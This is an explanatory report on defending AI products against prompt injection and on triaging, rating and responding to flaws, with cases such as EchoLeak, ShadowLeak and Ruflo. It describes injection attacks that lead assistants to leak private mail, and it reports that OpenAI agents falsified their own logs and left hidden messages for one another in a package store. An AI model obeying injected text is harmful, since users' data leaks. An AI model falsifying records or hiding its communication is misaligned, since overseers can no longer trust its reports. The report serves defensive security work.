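Products with several agents also need to verify which agent sent a request. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, might receive a request for access to payments that claims to come from the finance agent. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a cryptographic credential during setup and attaching a verifiable identity to every message between agents. The orchestrator should then not grant extra permissions based on a claimed role. This prevents impersonation, but a hijacked finance agent still holds its genuine credential, so it also needs narrow permissions.

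### Confirmation and logging

Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. Gavish lists user confirmation among the deterministic defences, but only the trigger is deterministic, because code can guarantee that the question appears but not that the user reads it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so Anthropic ran a controlled study to test whether people refuse dangerous ones. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

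Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that checks each action. It would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own code. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that frequent confirmation is a poor safeguard.

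Users may pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject more plans because the plans are worse, but the difference supports asking less often and about more important things.

Microsoft wants approval requirements to rise with how hard an action is to reverse and how much damage it could do. For the email assistant, the levels might look like this:

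| Action | If it goes wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | The user deletes the draft | None |
| Archive a message | The user moves it back | None, but the assistant lists what it moved |
| Send a reply outside the company | Nobody can reliably recall it | The user confirms the full address and text |
| Forward a whole folder outside the company | Many secrets leave at once | The user and an administrator both confirm |

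Microsoft advises building the approval question from the agent's actual tool calls, because a hijacked agent can describe a harmful action in harmless terms. A request that combines several actions should list each one separately, so that "tidy up and notify the team" can't hide a message to an outsider. Fixed code should decide when to ask for approval, since testers found ways to manipulate agents that made this decision themselves. A sudden increase in requests may mean that someone is trying to wear the user down.

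The last layer records what happened. Google tells the user when it has blocked something and links to an explanation. For the firm, David C suggests logging tool calls and potentially the model's full input and output. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one before it succeeds, though the logs offer little early warning of an attack that works the first time. The logs will also contain private mail, so they need protecting too.

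### From a new attack to an updated defence

Gavish describes the cycle Google uses to keep these layers current. Google learns of new attacks from human testers, automated testing, public reports and outside researchers, whom it rewards for their findings and invites to try unreleased features. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, label its technique and impact, and assign it an owner. The result goes into a central catalogue.

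A tool called Simula then generates variants of each attack. Google retrains its classifiers on part of this synthetic data and validates them on the rest. Engineers also use the data to refine the instructions for LLM-based defences and to train Gemini. Deterministic defences need only a configuration change, so Google can deploy them while the models are still in training.

Finally, Google simulates attacks on whole products such as Gmail and Docs, once with the new defence switched on and once without it. The test has to cover the whole product because different layers of defence can miss the same attacks. If a classifier and a trained model each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. But emails that read like routine requests from the personnel department may well get past both, so the combined miss rate could be close to 10%.

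The comparison isolates the effect of one defence, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to ship it. But the simulated attacks are derived from the catalogue, so a classifier can do well on unseen variants of known attacks and still miss a new technique. The Waterloo results suggest that generating more variants may not help. Gavish reports that the workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75% but gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the finished product resists attacks.

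### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of features are dangerous enough that a firm should avoid them at the design stage. The email assistant has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and external communication), and removing any one of them would prevent an injected instruction from leaking private data. Willison generally prefers to remove external communication because that reduces the product's usefulness least.

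OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads for data analysis. Even with the setting on, a prompt injection in an uploaded file can make an answer wrong, and connected apps may let data out. Willison welcomed the setting because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

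Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions or some other reliable check does:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Help Net Security describes this as a limit on how many of Willison's three properties an agent may have, but Meta's third property is broader than his. An agent that can delete files but cannot send data anywhere has Meta's property C without meeting the trifecta's requirement for external communication.

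Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the one in this example. The agent could read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without any private data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. Only the last option is practical for most customers, since they need an assistant that can read their mailbox, including mail from new correspondents. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. For instance, it could research on the open web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

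Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. An agent that complies with it can still give a misleading answer. Meta counts misinformation among the lower-consequence outcomes, but a user who believes a false summary can lose money by paying a forged invoice.

### Separating the plan from the email

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to keep all three properties by controlling how they interact. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the notes in Ben's latest email to Anna. A privileged LLM sees only this request and plans the task as a short program that fetches the email, extracts the notes, looks up Anna's address and sends her the notes. A second, quarantined LLM reads the email and extracts the notes, but it has no tools and can't change the plan, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add a step.

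An attacker might still corrupt the data that a correct plan uses. If the user asks the assistant to send the notes to "the address Ben gives", whoever controls Ben's email chooses the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how CaMeL handles this. The interpreter, the ordinary program that runs the plan, tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The firm could write a policy that rejects any recipient whose address came from an email.

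On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its task performance "comparable", but an average can hide which tasks it does worse on. The privileged LLM has to plan before seeing what an email contains, so a request such as "do whatever Anna asks in her message" doesn't fit the design. A strict policy also blocks some legitimate actions. Paying an invoice normally means using an account number from the invoice, and the tags can't show whether that number is genuine.

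Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that plans written in Python, even a restricted version, are hard to check before they run. But the design requires no change to the model, which suits a firm that rents one. Adoption still appears limited. Checking plans in advance was still work in progress for *CaMeLoT* in September 2026, and neither of Google's accounts of its Workspace defences mentions CaMeL.

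### Can training cure prompt injection?

People who build and study these defences disagree about whether a good enough model would make the other defences unnecessary. David C thinks it wouldn't, because training doesn't give a model a real boundary between instructions and data. Willison objects even to a 99% success rate, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. The companies with the most to gain from a solution have been cautious too. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Gavish makes a similar point for Google.

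By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was more confident. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The main evidence is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the safeguards switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%. Nearly all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, which fits the view that injection can be cured.

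The test is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not the ones tested. Ten runs of one scenario are also far from independent. If only the 72 scenarios are counted, the true success rate on similar scenarios could be as high as about 4% under the 3/n rule. Within weeks, according to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time.

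Some attacks would remain hard to resist even if a model could always identify the source of each sentence. Willison gives the example of a software package whose documentation tells the reader to run a second package, which turns out to be malicious. A coding agent has to follow installation instructions to be useful, and these look like any others. To recognise the attack, the agent would need information about the second package that isn't in the documentation.

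Companies don't rely on their employees' judgement alone. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker, who can be deceived. The worker's employer therefore uses software to cap the refunds that the worker can give. The case for a cap is stronger with an agent, because an attack that fools one copy may fool thousands of others on the same day. A cap is therefore useful even if the agent is harder to fool than an employee, a standard that OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to meet, though perhaps at too high a cost for some products.

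For now, the case for containment is stronger than the case for relying on better models wherever a single successful attack would do serious harm. An attacker can keep sending emails until one works, which may be tolerable when the assistant can only draft replies, but not when it can pay any account. Better models still matter because they reduce how often the other defences are needed and how often the product must interrupt its user. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even with auto mode on.

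## How flaws are reported, rated and fixed

A company learns about flaws in its AI products from its own testers, customers and outside researchers. Someone has to confirm each flaw, rate it, give it an owner and a deadline, check the fix and decide what to tell the public. Security people call the first steps triage.

### Confirming a report

An outside report of a flaw needs the same details as a red team's, including the number of attempts, because an attack on an AI product may work only some of the time. Suppose a researcher tells the firm behind the email assistant that a certain message makes the assistant send private mail to a stranger. An engineer sends the same message to a test mailbox ten times, and nothing happens. With ordinary software, ten failures would probably be enough to reject the report, but if this attack works 5% of the time, the engineer needs 59 attempts for a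 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

A record of the original conversation can also help confirm a flaw. Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation's ID when they report to its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. If the logs show that private data leaked even once, the flaw is real, even if no one can reproduce it. Microsoft still requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version before it pays, which could be difficult for an attack that rarely works.

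According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports in the first year that it offered rewards for reports about its generative AI products. Only about one in six led a product team to act, which was similar to the rate across Google's other products. Researchers now also use AI to write reports, and ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) says this led the Internet Bug Bounty, a scheme for widely used software, to pause submissions.

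But some of the extra reports are good. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* reports that 562 researchers shared a record $20 million, up from 344 who shared $17 million the year before. The average payment per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000, but Microsoft paid far more people for flaws it had accepted.

Once the engineer has confirmed a flaw, its rating determines how soon the product's owner must fix it. Microsoft says it always prioritises flaws rated critical or important, the top two of its four levels. An owner who can't fix a flaw in time needs someone with the authority to accept the risk. The law also sets deadlines for reporting some flaws.

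### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

A CVE identifier gives a flaw one public name, so that suppliers, customers and scanning tools can all refer to it the same way. Approved organisations assign the identifiers, including Microsoft for its own products. The identifier doesn't indicate how severe the flaw is. Most companies rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a non-profit called FIRST maintains. Version 4.0 is the latest, though many records still carry scores from version 3.1.

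A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10. It depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's click, and how far it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. In version 3.1, the analyst also decides whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. If anyone can easily exploit a flaw over the internet without a victim's click, and it exposes confidential data but doesn't affect integrity or availability, it scores 7.5 if the damage stays within the component and 8.6 if it spreads. With an email assistant, it isn't obvious whether the model and the mailbox are one component or two.

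Experts can agree on the facts about a flaw and still score it differently. EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, exploited the flaw CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both described it as exploitable over a network with no privileges and no action by the user.

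CVSS also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Version 3.1 rates an attack's complexity as low or high, so an injection that works 2% of the time may get the same score as one that works 90% of the time. The base score describes the product in general, but the damage depends on what each customer lets the product access. CVSS has optional metrics for a customer's circumstances, but they only help if the customer fills them in.

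CVSS fits harmful content worst, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice to a distressed user without leaking data or going down. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but that safety findings need an approach specific to each customer.

### Microsoft's severity scale for AI

Microsoft has published a separate scale for flaws in AI systems, which it introduced in 2023 with Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). These are the main entries in the November 2024 version:

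| Flaw | Condition | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Steals another user's data or takes privileged actions in their name, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but the victim has to do something, such as click | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only changes the output | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Poisoning a model or its training data | The model affects other users | Critical |
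| Poisoning a model or its training data | The model affects only the attacker | Low |
| Copying a model through its answers | The model is confidential | Critical |
| Reconstructing training records | The data is confidential | Important |
| Learning whether a record was in the training data | The data is confidential | Moderate |
| Extracting another user's input | The input is confidential | Important |
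| Extracting the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The entries on poisoning may have changed since 2024, because Microsoft removed that category from its Copilot bounty in September 2025 to match the classification. But Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was keeping its general criteria for deciding which flaws need a fix, even though people were finding flaws faster.

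The scale rates an injection by its result, which is its main strength. A strange answer doesn't count as a security flaw, however clever the prompt. Excluding leaked system prompts is harder to defend, given how much Microsoft's own testers gained from learning how agents worked internally. A system prompt should never contain a password, and Microsoft can reasonably decline to pay for every leaked prompt. A triage team should still record the leak, since a later report may show how it could be used as one step of a serious attack.

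### One flaw in three products

Suppose three products use the same rented model, and a hidden instruction works on it 2% of the time. On Microsoft's scale, this flaw would get quite different ratings across the three products.

| Product | What the instruction can do | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Distort the summary of a document that the user pasted in | Content issue |
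| Email assistant | Send private mail to a stranger | Critical, or important if the user must confirm each message |
| Coding agent with credentials | Use a developer's keys to change the firm's software | Critical, or important if the developer must approve each command |

The first rating is right only if the chatbot has no way to send data out, for example through images in its answers. The lower ratings for the other two products depend on people reading what they approve. Anthropic's study of permission prompts gives reason to doubt that they do, so a cautious team might leave both ratings at critical.

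The email assistant and the coding agent have the same top rating on the scale, but the coding agent could do far more damage. It might put malicious code into a product that thousands of companies install, whereas the email assistant exposes one company's mail. A firm with both flaws and one free engineer should probably fix the coding agent first.

The severity of a flaw can depend on how the user has set up the product. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another browser extension trigger the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's mail and documents. Manifold Security, which published the flaw, rated it high by default and critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

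### Estimating the loss in money

Managers who have to choose between repairs often want a figure in money. The usual calculation is

> expected annual loss = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

Here are some invented but plausible inputs for one customer of the email assistant:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Probability of success | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
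| Loss per success | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Expected annual loss | $200 | $70,000 | $25 million |

The highest estimate is 125,000 times the lowest, a range too wide to be much help in setting a budget. However, all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the three and repeating this thousands of times. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed scoring method for AI risks, starts from likelihood times impact and adds such a simulation to capture rare but very large losses.

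The calculation for the email assistant assumes that the inputs are independent, that each has a 90% chance of lying within its range, and that each is as likely to be double its middle value as half of it (a lognormal distribution). The estimate then has a 90% chance of falling between about $2,300 and $2.2 million. A few very bad cases pull the average up to about $620,000, nearly nine times the middle estimate, so a manager who saw only the middle estimate would badly underestimate the risk.

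Even the simulation can mislead. Tests can measure the probability of success, at least for known attacks, but the other two inputs are often guesses. The inputs aren't independent either, because attackers send more emails once they know that one works. One successful email can also go to every customer on the same day, so a supplier might lose everything in a week, a risk hidden by an average of $620,000 a year per customer. The calculation also omits harm to people whom the firm will never have to compensate.

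Estimating expected loss works better for comparing two fixes for the same flaw. If a confirmation step stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and a new filter stops 50%, they cut the expected loss by those same percentages. The guesses about attempts and losses affect both estimates equally, so they don't change which fix ranks higher.

### How Microsoft handled EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, and reported it privately to Microsoft. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*, the attacker only had to send an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, its answer could carry confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its link filter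 and its limits on outside images.

Microsoft had begun repairs by April and installed the full fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published the CVE record and Aim published its research. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them.

This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder stays silent until the company has a fix. It worked here in that the fix came before the flaw was made public, but the repair took about four months, whereas researchers in conventional security often give a company only 90 days. Reddy and Gujral conclude that the process prevented harm. That is probably right, although outsiders must take Microsoft's word for it, because the leaked data would have passed through Microsoft's service.

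ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, made this dependence even clearer. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own monitoring might not have detected the theft. OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Even when there is nothing to install, a public record helps customers work out what to ask the provider about their own accounts.

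Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production AI system. The claim is safer if limited to attacks that need no click, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product, Copilot, in February 2024. A hostile email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and put it into a link, which the user still had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had found another way to get data out.

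### When a patch isn't enough

The two Copilot flaws show that a patch can block one attack route without solving prompt injection itself, so companies often change the product instead. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications, though Reddy and Gujral note that these restrictions make it less useful. Such changes also protect against future attacks, but some customers lose a feature they liked.

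Other reported flaws lead to retraining. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in answer to one question, blocking that question would still leave countless rewordings that could draw out the same advice. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say that Google deals with such problems through "long-term, model-wide safety training". A reported case then becomes an example for the next training round, and nobody can promise the person who reported it a date for the fix. A firm that rents its model from a supplier can only pass the report on.

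Some weaknesses are part of what makes a feature useful. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security flaw, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a feature and needs protections against large-scale misuse. For example, an assistant that writes persuasive email for a sales team can also write it for a fraudster. Limits on volume and checks on new accounts will reduce this misuse more than any change to the code.

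Triage teams need an honest way to close these cases. For the email assistant, the owner could first turn off automatic sending, then ask the supplier for a better model, and keep the case open until a retest shows that the attack works rarely enough. The broader weakness stays on the list of residual risks after the case closes.

### What bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules show what a company treats as a security problem. Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three tiers of product. The flagship tier covers AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace apps. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the rest of Workspace, and the third tier covers most other uses of AI in Google's products.

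The top award in Google's AI bug bounty is for flaws that allow unauthorised actions to change a victim's account or data, at $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Flaws that allow the theft of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier. Bonuses can raise a single award to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

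Google's AI bug bounty programme accepts some prompt injections, although SecurityWeek lists them as excluded, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. Feedbagel's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty Program with Rewards Up to $30,000* lists two of Google's examples of qualifying flaws, and both are injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. Google excludes attacks that only make the model say something it shouldn't. It asks users to report those through the product, which records the model version and context its safety staff need.

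Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws by the time it launched its AI bug bounty programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts rewards across all its programmes at over $17 million for 2025, including more than $400,000 from one AI hacking event in Tokyo that April, but gives no total for AI. Press reports put the AI total at about $890,000 for the year but disagree on how much came from the new programme. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* says $350,000 did, while SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* says all of it did.

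Microsoft's Copilot bounty similarly excludes injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts and content issues. Awards range from $100 to $30,000, but awards in the category that includes prompt injection normally reach no more than $8,000. An injection that steals data might qualify for up to $12,000 as information disclosure, since Microsoft pays the highest award that applies. Conventional code injection can earn $30,000, so researchers motivated by money have more reason to look for conventional flaws. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full award.

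The bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product EchoLeak affected, ran only from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Microsoft excluded insecure agents that customers had built, so a company that builds its own agent can't count on the bounty to find the flaws in it.

OpenAI and Anthropic invite reports of certain jailbreaks. Feedbagel lists an OpenAI bounty for GPT-5.5 that asks specialists in red teaming, security or biology to test the model's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for such reports, for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. Both companies train frontier models that might help a criminal do serious harm, so a failed refusal can matter more to them than to a firm whose chatbot only answers questions about parcel deliveries.

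### Are jailbreaks vulnerabilities?

A jailbreak seems to fit NIST's broad definition of a vulnerability. People who object to the label mostly use a narrower, practical definition. A conventional attack harms someone other than the attacker, whereas many jailbreaks only give a user a rude or forbidden answer in their own conversation. There is also usually no faulty line of code to fix. A bug bounty that paid for every reworded prompt that worked would soon run out of money without making the product much safer.

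It can also be unclear whether a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 the White House produced a report on a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, she says the model refused one request about deliberately insecure code but agreed to a differently worded request to repair it. She called this "the model working as intended", since defenders need that help. Someone who wanted the model to refuse both requests would call the same behavior a bypass.

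The case for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities is strongest when the output could help someone attack other people. A company that tells governments its model won't help build malware has made a security claim that a jailbreak can disprove. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry lacks a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

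The draft runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

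If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the scoring stops at zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes. Reviewers may raise the final level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they may not lower it.

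Rating jailbreaks on a scale seems better than giving a yes-or-no answer. A product firm can accept jailbreak reports through the same channel as other flaws, then send most to the people who handle content and treat the few that could help an attacker harm others as security incidents. However, the scale is still a draft and covers only hacking. Two reviewers could easily disagree about how much a model adds to an expert's existing tools.

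### Legal protection for outside researchers

Someone who tests another company's live product may break its terms of use or a law against unauthorised access, even if they mean well. The company may also suspend their account, which ends the test. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Microsoft includes a safe harbour in its bounty terms.

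Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that such protection should also cover researchers whose findings aren't conventional security flaws. A researcher who studies whether a chatbot treats some users unfairly, for example, may find nothing that a bounty covers, and could be unsure whether its legal protection applies. The paper calls for AI companies to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. It also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it may affect, since a method that works on one model may work on others.

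Companies have reasons to be careful about promising not to take action against testers. A request for malware looks the same in the logs whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, and a broad promise would give the criminal an excuse. A company also can't waive other people's rights, so its promise doesn't protect a tester who reads another customer's mail, and it doesn't bind a prosecutor.

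Clear rules can reduce both problems. Microsoft asks researchers to use test accounts and, where possible, to mark the account name to help its staff tell a test from an attack. A firm could protect anyone who registers, stays within their own accounts, stops when they reach real data and reports promptly, whatever kind of flaw they are looking for. Dangerous subjects such as biological weapons justify stricter vetting. For most products, though, threatening honest researchers would do little to deter criminals, and the firm would hear about fewer of its flaws.

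## Monitoring products and responding to incidents

Red teams and bounty programmes look for flaws before an attacker uses them. A firm has to monitor a live product to notice an attack, and it relies on records made at the time to explain the attack afterwards.

### What to log

Suppose a customer of the email assistant learns that a stranger has received a copy of a bank letter. A conventional mail log shows that the customer's account sent a message at 10:14, but not whether the customer asked for that, the assistant made a mistake or a hidden instruction caused it. To find out, an engineer needs the text that the model processed before it acted.

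The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists what to record, including the time of each event, the person or program behind it, the full prompt, the output, the model's name and version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and an identifier that links all the events in a session. The retrieved documents matter most after an indirect prompt injection. The firm needs them as the model received them, because an attacker can edit a web page after the attack. It also needs the original output, because a rerun may not reproduce it.

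The coalition's list of fields leaves out the permissions the agent held at that moment, although the coalition recommends elsewhere that firms log authorisation events. Recording the permissions with each tool call is safer. If an administrator has since removed the assistant's right to send mail, an investigator who checks only the current settings could wrongly conclude that the leak was impossible. For actions that a user approved, the log should also contain the exact question the user saw.

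An AI agent must not be able to change its own log. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and another research group examined about 1,300 records of OpenAI agents. In roughly 7% of them, an agent had falsified something, for example by making one command appear in the record while a different one ran. The falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot. But if an agent's own environment writes the only record, the firm has no way to check that record.

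Complete logs create a serious privacy risk. For an email assistant, they amount to a second copy of the customers' mail, and an attacker who breaks into them can read it without having to trick the model. The coalition recommends privacy controls for logged prompts and advises firms to decide at the design stage how long to keep data. A firm could reasonably keep times, tool names, recipients and model versions for a long period, but encrypt the message text, delete it sooner and require two people to open it.

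But deleting text early can destroy evidence. In late July 2026, Anthropic searched its old test records and found break-ins dating back to April. A firm that deleted its text after 30 days couldn't have done the same. Such a firm could keep a hash of each retrieved email to check later whether a customer's copy matched what the model had read, but the hash would be useless if nobody still had the email.

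### Harmless events in a harmful session

Each step in the theft of the bank letter looks normal. The assistant opens a message from a new sender, searches the mailbox for financial documents and sends a message to a new address, all of which users ask it to do.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 ordinary sessions a day. Of these, 30% include mail from a new sender, 5% a search for financial documents and 4% a message to a new address. An alert for every financial search would go off 500 times a day, and one for every new address 400 times. If the three events are independent, the number of sessions that contain all of them is

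> 10,000 × 30% × 5% × 4% = 6

An analyst can read six sessions a day. The real number would be higher, because someone who pays a new supplier may well do all three. Checking the order of events and whether any text from the search appears in the outgoing message can narrow the rule.

Reviewing even a whole session may not be enough, because a poisoned memory can take effect days later. If each memory entry records the ID of the session that created it, an engineer can trace a message sent on Friday back to an email read on Monday. Session IDs help less when agents communicate through an unintended channel. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a store of software packages, where METR found about 1.2 million message entries among some 20 million files and folders.

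The coalition suggests using LLMs to flag suspicious sessions, with people reviewing a sample of high-risk ones. It warns that these monitors need strong protection too. They read the same hostile text as the product, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into both.

### From the first alert to the review

When an alert or a complaint comes in, someone has to decide whether there is an incident, how far it has spread and whose data it affects. The coalition gives an incident commander overall responsibility for these decisions and for taking a model offline. The first assessment will often be wrong, so the team should set a time to revisit it.

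Containment comes next, and the right measure depends on the product. The coalition recommends cutting off the suspect source for a product that retrieves documents, isolating sessions and resetting the memory for one with memory, and disabling tools for an agent. The firm behind the email assistant could switch off sending and outside images for every customer while leaving summaries on. It can do that quickly only if its engineers have already built separate switches for these features. If the only switch turns off the whole product, staff will probably hesitate to use it.

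The coalition wants investigators to make forensic copies before containment, because a memory reset can erase the planted instruction. But copying first is hard to justify while private mail is still leaving the company. A team can usually block the agent's tools and network access, pause it without shutting it down, and then copy its memory, logs and settings.

Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the credentials it held. An attacker who copied a mailbox's access key can still use it from another computer, so the firm has to revoke the key with the service that issued it. The firm should replace every credential the agent could read, not only the ones the log shows were used. It also needs to check for accounts created with those credentials, because they would still work after the credentials are replaced.

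After removing any poisoned memory, the firm restores the product in stages. The assistant might first write summaries, then write drafts, then send messages within the company, and finally send them outside it. Testers repeat the original attack before each stage. The coalition also recommends closer monitoring during recovery.

The coalition advises holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident, focusing on the system's weaknesses rather than blaming individuals. Each action needs an owner and a deadline, and the attack should be added to the regression suite. The coalition also suggests rehearsing incidents every quarter. Rehearsals can reveal gaps in the response, such as a key that nobody can revoke while one employee is away.

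### Why a patch didn't clean Ruflo

Ruflo is a platform for running AI agents. Its default installation left the software that connects agents to their tools open to anyone who could reach it over the network. Codekeeper reports that researchers at Noma Labs found 233 tools there that required no login. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-59726*, an attacker could have run commands, read the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, and altered the agents' stored memory. The flaw has a CVSS score of 10.0.

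The developers learned of the flaw on 30 June 2026 and released a fix within 24 hours, which is excellent by ordinary standards. But the fix only closes the connection. Stolen keys still work, and false memories still influence the agent's answers, perhaps long after the attacker has gone. ThreatCluster warns that compromised agents may keep operating after the update. Customers also need to replace their keys, audit the agents' memory and rebuild the containers (the packaged environments the software runs in).

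An agent's memory is the hardest of these to clean. A new key replaces an old one completely, and engineers can rebuild a container from a trusted file. But memory is mostly notes in ordinary language, and a false note about where the finance department wants invoices sent looks just like a true one. If each note includes its source, the firm can delete everything that came from an untrusted source during the exposed period. It then has to find any later notes the agent based on the deleted ones.

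Restoring an old backup is simpler, but the backup has to predate the exposure. Ruflo's flaw was in the default installation, so a server that outsiders could reach may have been exposed since its first day. In that case, its owner has no backup that is certain to be clean, and may have to erase the agent's memory and lose anything useful it had learned.

Whether to empty an agent's memory should depend on what the agent can do. Emptying it is sensible if the agent can run commands on company servers, even though Action1 lists no verified case of anyone exploiting the flaw. A manual review may be enough for an agent that only drafts text.

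### Using the published guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that traditional incident-response playbooks don't fit agents, especially those that act without human approval. The coalition's framework adapts NIST's general incident-response guidance to AI systems and adds playbooks that software can partly carry out.

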